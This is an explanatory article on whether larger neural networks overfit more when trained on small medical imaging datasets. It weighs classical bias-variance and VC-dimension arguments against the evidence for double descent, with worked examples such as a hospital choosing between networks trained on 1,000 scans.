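# Overfitting and double descent in large image classifiers trained on small datasets

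## Capacity, overfitting and what counts as a small dataset

Overfitting occurs when a machine learning model fits accidents of its training examples and, as a result, makes more mistakes on new ones. It is a common concern in medical imaging, where a hospital may have only a few hundred or a few thousand labelled images to train neural networks that usually have millions of parameters. Researchers disagree about whether larger networks overfit more under those conditions. Statistics textbooks have long taught that they do, but since the late 2010s experimenters have found many cases of double descent, in which error on new data rises as a model grows and then falls again past a certain size.

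### How training works

An image classifier takes an image and returns one category from a fixed list, such as "pneumonia" or "normal" for a chest X-ray. A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, one per pixel, so a scan of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, contains 50,176 numbers. A neural network puts these numbers through many layers of multiplication and addition to compute one score per category, then returns the category with the highest score.

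The multipliers are the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and *p* is how many there are. In a fully connected layer, every input has its own multiplier for every output, so *p* grows quickly. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) trained networks of this type on images of handwritten digits, with 784 pixels and ten possible answers. With a single middle layer of 50 units, such a network has 785 × 50 parameters going into the middle layer and 51 × 10 going into the answers, or 39,760 in total. The extra one in 785 and 51 is a constant that each unit adds. Most image classifiers rely mainly on convolutional layers, which slide a small grid of multipliers across the image, so the same few parameters are used at every position.

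In each training step, the computer runs the network on a small batch of labelled images and computes the loss, a number that grows as the network gives the correct category less probability. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so it is 0.11 when the correct category gets 90% and 2.3 when it gets 10%. The computer then uses calculus to find which direction of change in each parameter lowers the loss, and moves it slightly that way. Zuniga, Orozco-Rosas and Picos (2026), in *A comparison of CNN architectures for Alzheimer's disease detection in single-view MRI*, trained ten networks to sort brain scans by stage of dementia. They trained each network for 25 passes of 3,200 images in batches of four, for a total of 20,000 steps.

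Training error is the share of training images that the finished network gets wrong. For *n* training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ and a network $h$, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[h(x_i) \neq y_i],$$

where the symbol $\mathbb{1}$ counts one for each mistake and zero otherwise. Test error is the error on images that played no part in training, and it is the figure a doctor would care about. Training pushes down the loss on the training images only, so a low training error guarantees nothing about new patients. Researchers usually hold back a third portion of the data as well, the validation set, for choosing settings. Zuniga and colleagues kept each network's parameters from whichever pass scored best on 800 validation images, and only then measured test error on 600 others.

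### Capacity and overfitting

Capacity is the range of labellings that a model can fit. A model with low capacity might learn only a rule such as "any scan with a large bright patch is abnormal", while a model with high capacity can also fit labels that follow no rule. Ordinary image networks have high capacity. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) trained them on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, after replacing all the training labels with random ones and without changing the training settings. The networks still reached zero training error, but their test error was 90%, the same as guessing among ten categories.

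Fitting random labels is pure overfitting, because the labels have no real relationship to the images. Overfitting on hospital data would be milder and harder to spot. For example, if most of the pneumonia X-rays in the training set came from one ward, a network could reach a low training error by relying on that ward's marker in the corner of the film, and then fail on patients from elsewhere.

Researchers often measure capacity by the number of parameters, *p*, as Belkin and colleagues do. This is convenient but imperfect, because what a network can fit also depends on training time and regularization.

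Interpolation means fitting the training set with zero error. The networks with random labels interpolated, as does a network that returns the recorded diagnosis for all 800 training scans. The interpolation threshold is the model size at which training error first reaches about zero. Belkin and colleagues expect it at roughly *n* parameters for a yes-or-no task and roughly *n* × *K* for a task with *K* categories. In their experiment with 4,000 digits and ten categories, the threshold was near 40,000 parameters, so the 50-unit network above is almost exactly at the threshold. A network well past the threshold is overparameterised, and one short of it is underparameterised.

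Label noise means wrong labels in the training set. If 5% of 800 training scans carry the wrong diagnosis, a network that interpolates the training set, reaching zero training error, has reproduced 40 mistakes. Medical data are prone to label noise because expert labelling is expensive. In *Project Imaging-X*, a survey of more than 1,000 open medical imaging datasets, Tang, Deng and colleagues (2026) warn that large collections often take their labels from radiology reports, and that these labels can be noisy and imprecise.

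Regularisation is anything that limits how closely a network fits its training data. Weight decay adds a penalty to the loss, proportional to the sum of the squared parameters, which keeps the parameters small. Dropout switches off a random share of units at each training step (half of them, in the final layers of eight of the ten dementia networks), and early stopping ends training before the network has fitted everything it could. Data augmentation alters the training images in ways that keep their labels correct. Which alterations are harmless depends on the subject. In *Image Classification with Small Datasets*, Brigato, Barz and colleagues (2022) flipped photographs of skin lesions both horizontally and vertically, but never flipped their images of medieval handwriting. Regularisation does not necessarily prevent a network from fitting noise. According to *Benign interpolation and Occam's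 razor* (2026), most of the networks in the 2016 experiments still fitted random data extremely well with one or more regularisers switched on.

A network also needs starting values for its parameters. Training from scratch starts with random values and uses no other dataset. Pretraining means training first on a large dataset, usually ImageNet, which has about a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Fine-tuning means continuing that training on the small dataset. Zuniga and colleagues started with parameters pretrained on ImageNet, trained only the final layers for five passes over the brain scans, and then adjusted every parameter for 20 more passes with a learning rate (the setting that scales each step) one tenth as large. Brigato and colleagues reserve the phrase "learning from small datasets" for training from scratch. Pretraining is awkward for some images, such as satellite pictures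 with 13 colour channels where ImageNet has three, so only the small dataset is available for training on them.

### How large the networks are, and how small the data

*Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) compared standard image networks with much smaller ones on medical tasks. Its ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer convolutional network, had 23,570,408 parameters, and its smallest convolutional network had 1,076,480. The counts below come from *Models and pre-trained weights*, part of the documentation for PyTorch, a popular neural network library.

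| Network | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Small, for phones | 2.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 |
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 86.6 |
| VGG16, an older convolutional network | 138.4 |
| ViT-H/14, a very large vision transformer | 632.0 |

These figures are slightly higher than those in medical papers because they include an output layer for ImageNet's 1,000 categories. In ResNet-50 that layer has about two million parameters, and a hospital classifying images into two or five diagnoses would replace it with a far smaller one. Parameters can also be distributed very unevenly across a network's layers. In the version of VGG16 that Zuniga and colleagues used, the last few layers contain 89% of the 134.3 million parameters.

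Medical datasets are small by comparison. Tang and colleagues find that most public ones contain only thousands of images. A well-known lung nodule collection has 1,018 chest CT scans, a knee MRI collection has 1,370, and only 16 of the 41 endoscopy datasets in the survey exceed 1,000 images. In brain imaging, according to *Challenges for machine learning in clinical translation of big data imaging studies* (2021), people commonly regard a thousand images as a large dataset, and many specific tasks have only hundreds of subjects. *MedMNIST v2* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2021) combines 18 biomedical datasets into one benchmark, and a selection of them shows how much their sizes vary.

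| Images | Total | Used for training |
|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 780 | 546 |
| Photographs of the retina | 1,600 | 1,080 |
| Chest X-rays of children | 5,856 | 4,708 |
| Skin lesions | 10,015 | 7,007 |
| Kidney cells under the microscope | 236,386 | 165,466 |

There is no agreed threshold for a small dataset. Raghu and colleagues, whose two datasets had around 200,000 images each, describe 5,000 images as a "very small data regime". Brigato and colleagues use "small" to mean tens or hundreds of images per category. Four of their five benchmark datasets have 500 to 600 training images in total, and one of these four consists of 560 photographs of skin lesions in seven categories. A range from a few hundred to a few thousand training images covers both usages. ResNet-50 has about 24 parameters for each image in ImageNet, but about 24,000 for each image in a dataset of 1,000.

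The number of images can overstate how much data there is. The brain-scan collection behind the dementia study has 86,437 images, but they are slices from only 416 people. One of the abdominal datasets in MedMNIST v2 has 34,581 training images from 115 CT scans, or about 300 per scan. Slices from the same patient resemble each other far more than slices from different patients, so another slice adds much less information than a new patient would. If one patient's slices are in both the training set and the test set, the network can also score well by recognising the patient, making the test error look lower than it should. Yang and colleagues therefore split their data by patient wherever the source had no official split.

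Scarce data also make the measured test error uncertain. If the true error is *e* and the test set has *N* independent images, the measured error has a standard error of $\sqrt{e(1-e)/N}$. For the 156 breast ultrasound test images and a true error of 10%, the standard error is 2.4 percentage points. Two networks whose measured errors differ by a point or two on such a test set may have the same true error.

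### A hospital with 1,000 scans

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 labelled scans and must choose between a network of 11 million parameters and one of 43 million. It trains on 800 scans and tests on the other 200. The smaller network has about 14,000 parameters per training scan and the larger about 54,000. Ordinary networks have fit random labels, so either could probably fit all 800 labels, right or wrong, but the hospital wants to know which will make fewer mistakes on its next patients.

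The two sizes match real networks. Zuniga and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 with 11.3 million parameters and a ResNet-101 with 43.0 million on 2,500 distinct brain images. On 600 test images, ResNet-18 made 36 errors and ResNet-101 made 47. This is weak evidence that the smaller network is better, because each network had one training run and chance alone gives a difference of this kind a standard error of up to nine images. The split is also reported in images, not patients, so if slices of one brain were in both the training and test sets, the error counts are too low for every network. Errors do not follow size among the other eight networks either. VGG16, the largest at 134.3 million parameters, made the fewest errors (28), and the smallest network, at 4.2 million, made the most (71).

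People choosing between a smaller and a larger network give three different answers. One is that the larger network is riskier because extra parameters make it easier to fit noise. Textbooks draw this lesson from the bias-variance trade-off, which describes how a model can be too simple or too flexible. This view is common in medical papers. In *Automated brain tumor detection in MRI images using CNN and ResNet architectures*, Annapurna, Asha and colleagues (2025) got 97% accuracy from ResNet-18 and 96% from ResNet-50 on a dataset of 3,929 images, and said the smaller network's fewer parameters reduced overfitting. With 15% of the images in the test set, that one-point gap is about six scans.

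Belkin and colleagues' work on double descent instead suggests that the larger network is at least as good, because both networks are far past the interpolation threshold, where test error falls as models grow.

The remaining answer is that a network's starting values, regularisation and design affect its test error more than its parameter count does. Belkin and colleagues themselves supply part of the argument for this view. Many settings of a large network's parameters fit the same 800 scans perfectly, and the method's inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it prefer some of these solutions over others, determines which one the hospital gets. Belkin and colleagues write that capacity does not necessarily reflect how well that bias suits the problem.

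## The case that more parameters raise the risk of overfitting

The textbook case for the smaller network rests on a kind of error that a single hospital cannot observe. Suppose that many hospitals each collect 800 scans from the same population and train the same kind of model. The models will differ because the scans differ. Let $f(x)$ be the true chance that a patient with scan $x$ has pneumonia, $h_S(x)$ the chance that a model gives after training on sample $S$, and $y$ the patient's actual label, 1 for pneumonia and 0 otherwise. The expected squared error, over hospitals and over patients with such a scan, splits into three terms:

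$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-h_S(x))^2\big]=\underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}_S[h_S(x)]-f(x)\big)^2}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S\big[(h_S(x)-\mathbb{E}_S[h_S(x)])^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}+\underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}}$$

Bias is the distance between the models' average prediction and $f(x)$. Variance measures how much the models' predictions scatter around that average. Noise is the uncertainty that remains even when $f(x)$ is known, because two patients with near-identical scans can have different diagnoses. If $f(x)$ is 0.6 for a scan and four hospitals' models predict 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, the average prediction is 0.7, so the squared bias is 0.01. The variance is 0.05 and the noise is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the expected squared error is the sum of the three, 0.30.

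Variance tends to grow with capacity because a more flexible model fits its training sample more closely, including the noise. In linear regression, when least squares fits $p$ parameters to $n$ examples and $p$ is no larger than $n$, the variance averaged over the training inputs is exactly $\frac{p}{n}\sigma^2$. The labels contain $n$ independent noise components, and $p$ parameters can reproduce $p$ of them. With 800 scans, a model with 8 parameters fits 1% of the noise variance and a model with 400 fits half. With a million scans, 400 parameters fit 0.04%. Bias usually falls as capacity grows, since a larger model can come closer to $f$. The sum of bias and variance therefore falls at first and then rises, which gives the U-shaped curve of test error found in textbooks.

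There is good evidence for that curve in some methods. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (Neal, 2019) reviews measurements that show it in decision trees, smoothing splines and nearest-neighbour classifiers. A nearest-neighbour classifier averages the labels of the *k* training images most similar to the new one, so at *k* = 1 it copies a single label, even if that label is wrong. Its variance shrinks as 1/*k*.

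### A guarantee that depends on capacity

A hospital has only one training set, so it might prefer a guarantee about its own model to an average over hypothetical training sets. Statistical learning theory provides such a guarantee by accounting for the possibility that a model fits its training data by chance. If 1,024 rules guess at random between two labels for each of ten scans, on average one of them will label all ten correctly, but its zero training error doesn't help predict whether it will label an eleventh correctly. The more distinct labellings a model can produce, the more likely it is to fit the training data by chance.

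The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this. It is the size of the largest set of examples that a class of models can label in every possible way. Straight lines that divide a plane have VC dimension 3: they can split three points (not all in a row) in all eight ways, but no arrangement of four points allows all sixteen. For a class with VC dimension $d$, Neal gives a standard bound for two-category tasks. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $n$ training examples, every model in the class satisfies

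$$\text{true error}\;\le\;\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln\frac{2en}{d}+8\ln\frac{4}{\delta}}{n}}$$

where the true error is the error over the whole population. The square root is the guaranteed gap. It grows with capacity and shrinks with sample size. Setting $\delta$ to 0.05 gives these values, in percentage points:

| VC dimension | Gap with 1,000,000 images | Gap with 500 images |
|---|---|---|
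| 1 | 1.3 | 44 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 98 |
| 100 | 9.4 | over 100 |
| 1,000 | 26 | over 100 |

Increasing the VC dimension from 1 to 10 raises the guaranteed limit on the gap between training and test error by two percentage points with a million images, and by 54 points with 500. The same increase in model capacity can therefore weaken the guarantee much more on a small dataset. A limit above 100 points guarantees nothing, since no error rate exceeds 100%.

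Adding parameters to a neural network raises its VC dimension. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) shows that a network with $p$ parameters in $L$ layers has a VC dimension of at most a constant times $pL\log p$, and that some networks of that size come close to this bound. The result covers networks with piecewise linear units, which most image classifiers use.

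### Fewer samples, fewer parameters

Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, applied this theory to network size. They estimated that, ignoring constants and logarithms, a network with $p$ parameters needs about $p/\varepsilon$ training examples to reach an error of $\varepsilon$. For 10% error that means ten examples per parameter, a rule of thumb they credit to Bernard Widrow. They also proved a partial converse for fully connected networks with one middle layer of on-off units. If the number of examples is below a threshold of order $p/\varepsilon$, any learning algorithm will fail a fixed share of the time on some populations, even though some parameter settings would classify those populations correctly.

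Medical researchers use versions of the same rule. In radiomics, which computes large numbers of texture and shape measurements from each scan, *Radiomics signature of osteoarthritis* recommends keeping at most one measurement for every ten samples. *Shallow and deep learning classifiers in medical image analysis* reports a minimum of 10 to 15 samples per input feature for logistic regression, and favors simple algorithms for small datasets.

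The rule of ten scans per parameter is impractical for deep networks. Under it, 800 scans would support a model with 80 parameters, and ResNet-18 would need more than 110 million scans. *Learning deep architectures for the interpretation of first-trimester fetal echocardiography (LIFE)*, a protocol for a study of fetal heart ultrasound, calls such heuristics unusable for networks with millions of parameters and instead uses 1,000 images per category, the number familiar from ImageNet.

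Some researchers with small datasets still choose smaller networks to limit overfitting. In *Automated FAZ segmentation and diabetic retinopathy classification using OCTA images*, Saeidian, Riazi-Esfahani and colleagues (2025) had 253 retinal scans from 161 people. They chose GoogLeNet, with about 6.8 million parameters, over ResNet-50, with 25.6 million, partly because the smaller number "mitigates overfitting". In *Automated Collateral Classification on CT Angiography in Acute Ischemic Stroke*, Ku and Ger (2026) had data from 157 stroke patients and limited their networks to five convolutional layers because "overly deep models may lead to a higher risk of overfitting", though their own comparisons of network sizes gave mixed results.

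D'souza, Huang and Yeh (2020), in *Structural Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, used the VC dimension as a design limit. They listed every network structure they could build from a fixed set of layers with an estimated VC dimension under a cap, and trained all of them on small samples. For handwritten digits, the cap was 3.5 million and the largest sample was 1,000 images. The cap kept the search manageable, but with so few images the VC bound gives no guarantee on test error, even for a network with a VC dimension a thousandth of the cap.

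### Networks that can fit anything

The bound has to hold for every possible population and every model in the class, so it is very conservative. Turmon and Fine, in *Sample Size Requirements For Feedforward Neural Networks*, calculated that a classic version requires 68,000 examples to keep the gap within 10 points for a tiny network of VC dimension 50. Practitioners successfully trained such networks on orders of magnitude fewer examples. A loose bound could still be useful if it ranked networks correctly, and this was a common defence of it for many years.

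The random-label experiments in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, undercut that defence. The table compares training on random labels with training on true labels, using the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images without data augmentation or weight decay. All four networks reached zero training error on the true labels.

| Network | Parameters | Training error, random labels | Test error, true labels |
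|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 0.0% | 14.3% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 0.2% | 23.9% |
| Fully connected, three middle layers | 1,735,178 | 0.0% | 47.6% |
| Fully connected, one middle layer | 1,209,866 | 0.7% | 49.5% |

A capacity bound doesn't depend on the labels, so the same bound on the gap between training and test accuracy must hold whether a network is trained on true or random labels. The small Inception network had a gap of 90 points with random labels, so its bound must be at least about 90 points. That bound is correct but uninformative for the true labels, where the gap was 14 points. Capacity bounds also don't rank the networks by test error. All four networks could fit almost any labelling of the images, and their parameter counts were within 45% of each other, yet the worst had more than three times the test error of the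 best.

The training procedure that fits a network to correct labels also fitted random labels with the same settings, and took only a small constant factor longer. The result held at a larger scale too, where a network called Inception V3 fitted 95.2% of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images after the researchers had given them random labels from 1,000 categories. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* concludes that the set of models training can reach is not simple. Defenders of the classical view therefore cannot easily dismiss a network's nominal capacity by arguing that training reaches only a small, simple subset of the models it could represent.

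The hospital with 800 training scans is choosing between networks with 11 million and 43 million parameters. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ parameters can reproduce any labelling of $n$ images of $d$ pixels. For 800 scans of 224 by 224 pixels, that is 51,776 parameters, less than half a percent of the smaller network's total. If both networks can fit every labelling of the scans, the bound on the gap between training and test accuracy exceeds 100 points for both, so it doesn't favour either network. The same applies to choosing between GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 for 253 retinal scans. The classical theory protects only models with very few parameters, so switching from a very large network to a smaller but still large one provides no protection.

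### Measuring the variance directly

The variance argument doesn't depend on worst cases, so the random-label experiments don't refute it, but it does require variance to rise as networks grow. The best-known claim that it does comes from a 1992 paper by Stuart Geman and colleagues, who introduced the bias-variance decomposition to neural network research. Neal reexamined their plots and found that variance fell over roughly the last two thirds of the range of network sizes in their handwriting experiment. Geman and colleagues had noticed the drop and attributed it to convergence problems and early stopping.

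Neal and co-authors then repeated the test with modern methods. They drew resampled training sets, trained 50 networks of each width, and measured how much the predictions varied. One experiment used only 100 handwritten digits for training, which should have strongly favored the classical view, but bias, variance and test error all fell as the networks widened. *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* (2023), a study of eight ResNet sizes on CIFAR-10, also limits the classical trade-off to relatively small models. These measurements are consistent with the finding that error can fall again beyond the interpolation threshold.

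These results don't settle the question for scans. Handwritten digits are easy to classify and have few wrong labels. Neal's networks had a single hidden layer, and the trend was different when networks became deeper instead of wider. The result with 100 training digits also required tuning the step size separately for each width. With one step size for all widths, bias no longer fell steadily.

### What an uninformative bound leaves open

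An upper bound of more than 100 percentage points on the gap between training and test accuracy is compatible with any outcome, including very poor test results. Large networks that do well on CIFAR-10 show that high capacity doesn't always cause failure, but they don't show that it is safe. Baum and Haussler's converse still holds: for some populations, a learner with too few examples for its network size will fail. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the more general point that a class of functions can be learned with a guarantee over all populations exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Without that guarantee, a network's performance depends on how well its inductive biases suit the images, which its parameter count doesn't measure.

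The sample sizes are another reason for caution. The small Inception network had 33 parameters per training image, while the hospital's smaller network has about 14,000 per scan. More importantly, 50,000 images constrain the right answer far better than 800 do. Golestaneh, Taheri and Lederer (2025), in *How many samples are needed to train a deep neural network?*, found that the generalisation error of standard networks shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training samples. Halving the error therefore takes four times as much data, compared with twice as much under the $1/n$ rate of traditional statistics. Sheppert (2026), in *Techniques for mitigating overfitting in machine learning*, accepts that VC bounds alone are a poor guide to modern networks but still considers them a useful warning when data are scarce. Sheppert advises either limiting effective capacity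 or adding outside knowledge through pretraining.

Fitting noise also raises test error. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the labels in their random-label experiments, the networks still fitted every one, and test error climbed steadily with the share of corrupted labels. For medical data, where wrong labels are common, this is the most direct evidence for the classical worry. Training error also becomes useless as a check. If 5% of diagnoses are wrong at random, among new patients as well as in the training set, a network that fits every training label has a training error of zero but a measured error on new scans of at least about 5%, however many scans the hospital collects.

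## The case that error falls again in larger models

Belkin and colleagues enlarged models past the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can first fit its training set exactly. Up to the threshold, they found the textbook U-shaped curve. Beyond it, test error fell again, usually to below the earlier minimum. If they are right, the classical warning about overfitting applies mainly to models near the threshold, and someone who stops enlarging a model when its test error starts to rise may miss larger models with lower error.

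### Random features on handwritten digits

Their cleanest experiment uses a simplified network in which training adjusts only the last layer. Each first-layer unit, called a random Fourier feature, multiplies the pixels by random numbers that never change and passes the total through a wave function. The output is a weighted sum of $N$ such features,

$$h(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{N} a_k\, e^{\sqrt{-1}\,\langle v_k,\,x\rangle}$$

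where $x$ is the image, $v_k$ holds the random multipliers for feature $k$, and $a_k$ is the coefficient that training sets. Linear regression finds the best coefficients exactly, so there is no doubt about whether training has finished. When many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly, Belkin and colleagues choose the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest sum of squares.

They trained this model with squared loss on 10,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and varied $N$. Test error first followed the U. At 10,000 features, one per training image, the model first fitted the training set exactly, and its test error was so high that it could not classify digits. With more features, the error dropped steeply and went below the bottom of the U. Error was lowest in the limit of infinitely many features, which a standard method called a kernel machine computes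 directly.

The norm of the coefficients (the square root of the sum of their squares) also peaked at 10,000 features. Belkin and colleagues found the same pattern in house numbers, speech recordings, newsgroup posts and small colour photographs converted to greyscale, each time with the peak at 10,000 features for 10,000 examples. They ran each of these experiments once because the results were very consistent.

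### A network that trains every parameter

Belkin and colleagues next trained fully connected networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST images, adjusting all the parameters. Test error peaked, as expected, when the number of parameters was about the number of samples times the number of categories, which for these networks means about 50 hidden units. They coded each label as ten numbers, a 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the other nine, and squared loss trains the network to match all ten. With 4,000 images there are 40,000 numbers to match, so an exact fit should take about 40,000 parameters. The same count works for the random features, because each of the 10,000 features has a separate coefficient for each digit.

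The networks on the two sides of the peak differed in more than size. Small networks often get stuck at a poor fit, which makes error vary erratically from one size to the next and can hide the double descent curve. Belkin and colleagues therefore started each network below the threshold from the trained parameters of a smaller one, cut its step size by 10% every 500 passes, and stopped training once it classified every training image correctly. Networks above the threshold started from random parameters and trained for 6,000 passes with a fixed step size. A rerun with random starting parameters at every size gave noisier results but still showed double descent. The paper describes no similar check of the step size or the stopping rule.

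The peak was also narrow, so a researcher who tried 10, 100 and 1,000 hidden units could miss it and conclude that larger networks are always better.

### Forests of decision trees

A decision tree sorts images by a series of yes-or-no questions that end at points called leaves. A tree with one leaf per training image can fit any training set exactly. Belkin and colleagues let trees grow more leaves until they fitted 10,000 MNIST images, then averaged larger and larger numbers of these trees. Test error again rose to a peak and fell. This is weaker evidence than the other two experiments, because capacity was increased by adding leaves to each tree before the peak and by adding trees after it, and later reanalyses attribute the peak to that switch.

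They saw a similar curve with boosting, which adds small trees one after another to correct the remaining errors. The curve became less distinct when they reduced each tree's contribution, which acts as regularisation.

### Why a larger model can contain a simpler fit

Every model beyond the threshold has zero training error, so training error can't explain why some of them do better on new images. Belkin and colleagues propose that larger models do better because they can fit the same data with smoother functions, meaning ones that change less abruptly between training points. Belkin (2021), in *Fit without fear*, gives the argument in its simplest form. Suppose a larger model can produce every function that a smaller one can. Let $S_1$ be the set of functions from the smaller model that fit the training data exactly, $S_2$ the same set for the larger model, and $\|f\|$ a measure of roughness.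 Since $S_2$ contains all of $S_1$,

$$\min_{f\in S_2}\|f\|\;\le\;\min_{f\in S_1}\|f\|$$

For example, suppose that fitting the data requires $a_1+a_2=1$. A model with only $a_1$ must set it to 1, so its sum of squares is 1. A model with both coefficients can set each to ½, for a sum of squares of ½.

Belkin and colleagues show the effect on ten data points with one input each. They fitted the points exactly with 40 random features and again with 4,000, using features made of straight-line segments both times. The scaled norm of the coefficients was about 695 for the first curve and about 159 for the second, which looks much smoother. At the threshold, a linear model generally has only one exact fit, however extreme, and the algebra of linear regression shows how extreme that fit can be.

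The argument needs two assumptions. One is that smooth functions suit the problem. For labels without noise, Belkin and colleagues prove a result that supports this. If the true function $h^*$ belongs to the kernel machine's family and the $n$ training inputs are spread evenly over a cube in $d$ dimensions, then with high probability any function $h$ in the family that fits all the labels satisfies

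$$\sup_x |h(x)-h^*(x)| \;<\; A\,e^{-B(n/\log n)^{1/d}}\,\big(\|h^*\|+\|h\|\big)$$

for constants $A$ and $B$. The bound on the worst-case error is lowest for the exact fit with the smallest norm. It gives very little credit for extra images, however. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, $(n/\log n)^{1/d}$ rises only from 1.006 to 1.009 as $n$ goes from 800 to 10,000.

The other assumption is that training finds the smooth fit. This holds in linear models, where gradient descent from zero ends at the minimum-norm solution. Each step adds a weighted sum of the training examples to the coefficients, so the final coefficients are also a weighted sum of the examples, and the minimum-norm solution is the only exact fit of that form.

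### Fitting wrong labels at little cost

A smooth function that fits every label also fits the wrong ones, which was the strongest part of the classical case. Belkin replies that the damage can be local. If the corners of a triangle are training points, two labeled correctly and one incorrectly, a method that predicts by interpolating between them misclassifies only the quarter of the triangle nearest the mislabeled corner. In $d$ dimensions the misclassified share is $1/2^d$, or about a thousandth in ten dimensions.

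Kernel machines seem to tolerate noise in a similar way. In experiments that Belkin reports, researchers replaced 80% of the training labels at random. The kernel machines fitted every label and still came close to the lowest achievable error on test data with the same corruption. Deep networks did worse in experiments by Zhang and colleagues, where test error rose steadily as the share of wrong labels grew.

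Label noise can also determine which side of the peak has lower test error. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* reports experiments on networks with hidden layers of different sizes, which generally showed double descent. After long training, the larger networks had lower test error when there was little label noise, and the smaller ones did when there was a lot. Error can therefore fall again after the peak and still end above its earlier minimum, which matters more to a hospital with unreliable labels than whether the peak exists.

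### What is shown and what is conjectured

Belkin and colleagues demonstrated double descent in random-feature models, networks with one hidden layer and ensembles of trees, all trained with squared loss. Their explanation is best supported for the random-feature models, where they imposed the minimum-norm rule themselves. For the networks that train every parameter, they say only that the results are compatible with the conjecture that the usual training methods tend to find solutions with small norms. They did not test deep convolutional networks, though other researchers have since found double descent in some of them.

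Theory is most advanced for the simpler models. *Two Models of Double Descent for Weak Features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2020) proves that in two linear models error peaks when $p$ is close to $n$, and sometimes falls towards its minimum as $p$ grows further. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), theorists can characterise the peak rigorously in linear regression, random features and kernel methods, but they still have no complete theory.

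Belkin proposes analyzing deep networks by treating very wide ones as almost linear models. As the layers widen, the output becomes nearly a linear function of the parameters within a fixed distance of their starting values, so training resembles fitting a kernel machine. A single narrow layer breaks the approximation, and training with cross-entropy generally moves the parameters too far for it to hold. Belkin leaves open whether the approach can explain why practical networks do well on new data.

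The choice of loss could itself matter. *Understanding Overparametrization in Survival Models through Interpolation* (2025), a study of models that predict the time until an event such as death, finds that the presence and shape of double descent depend crucially on the loss function.

### Large networks on small datasets

Belkin and colleagues separate large datasets from small ones by multiplying the number of samples by the number of categories, which estimates how many parameters a network needs to interpolate the data. A network might need around a billion parameters to interpolate ImageNet, more than many ImageNet networks have, so they consider the classical U-shaped curve the better guide for that dataset. The same networks would be far past the interpolation threshold on smaller datasets, and they say that training to zero error there often gives good test performance.

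For 800 scans in five diagnostic categories, the rule puts the threshold near 4,000 parameters. A network with 11 million parameters has about 2,750 times that many, and one with 43 million has more than 10,000 times that many. In the random-feature experiment, error kept falling as the model grew, and the norm levelled off towards the kernel machine's value. If deep networks behave the same way, the larger network should perform only slightly better than the smaller one.

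The evidence for this extrapolation is thin. Belkin and colleagues support the statement about small datasets by citing the experiments of Zhang and colleagues. The rule puts the threshold for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images in those experiments at 500,000 parameters, so the four networks trained on them were only about two to four times past it. The experiments also cast doubt on the rule for deep networks. Inception V3 fitted 95% of ImageNet's images with random labels, though it has far fewer than the more than a billion parameters the rule requires. One likely reason is that a correct classification only requires the right category to have the highest score, which is easier than matching every output exactly.

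Belkin and colleagues came closest to a hospital's sample size in an artificial problem, where they fitted a function on a circle from samples of 64 to 2,048 points, with and without noise, and averaged 20 trials. With 256 points, the error peaked at 256 parameters and ended below the bottom of the U. Other sample sizes gave similar results. A function of one variable is very different from a chest X-ray, so this shows only that small samples don't prevent a second descent.

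### Earlier sightings

In the journal version of their paper, Belkin and colleagues (2019) called the pattern "previously unknown" and gave several reasons why researchers might have overlooked it. Classical statistics usually works with a small, fixed set of features, so capacity never grows past the threshold. More flexible statistical methods almost always include regularisation, which can flatten the peak. Random features were invented to save computing time, which they do only with far fewer features than examples. For neural networks, the peak is narrow, small networks train erratically, and practitioners usually stop training once the estimated test error no longer improves.

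In *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020) replied that researchers had already noticed the curve by 1989, when Vallet and co-workers found it using minimum-norm linear regression on artificial data. Vallet's group kept the model fixed and varied the number of training examples. In that setup, error rises as the number of examples approaches the number of parameters, so collecting more data can make a model worse for a while. In a related paper, *Solving the problem of overfitting of the pseudo-inverse solution for classification learning*, Vallet, Cailton and Refregier (1989) linked the overfitting to the spread of the eigenvalues of the data's covariance matrix, which measure how much the data vary in different directions.

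Physicists soon gave the result a theoretical basis. Loog and colleagues credit Manfred Opper and co-workers with a 1990 proof that, for very large models in particular settings, the minimum-norm solution improves as soon as the ratio of examples to parameters moves away from one in either direction. They also credit Robert Duin with the first curves on real data that resemble those of 2019. *Classifiers in almost empty spaces* (Duin, 2000) is about building reliable classifiers from very small samples, including classifiers that work directly on an image's pixels. Duin and Marina Skurichina had already shown that adding random features can reduce error when the number of features equals the number of examples.

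In *curse of dimensionality*, an article on the pattern-recognition website 37steps, a lecturer recalls telling hundreds of students over 25 years to avoid using many features relative to the sample size. The lecturer dropped the claim after support vector machines, which separate categories by the widest possible margin, and neural networks kept giving good results in cases where the lecturer had expected them to fail.

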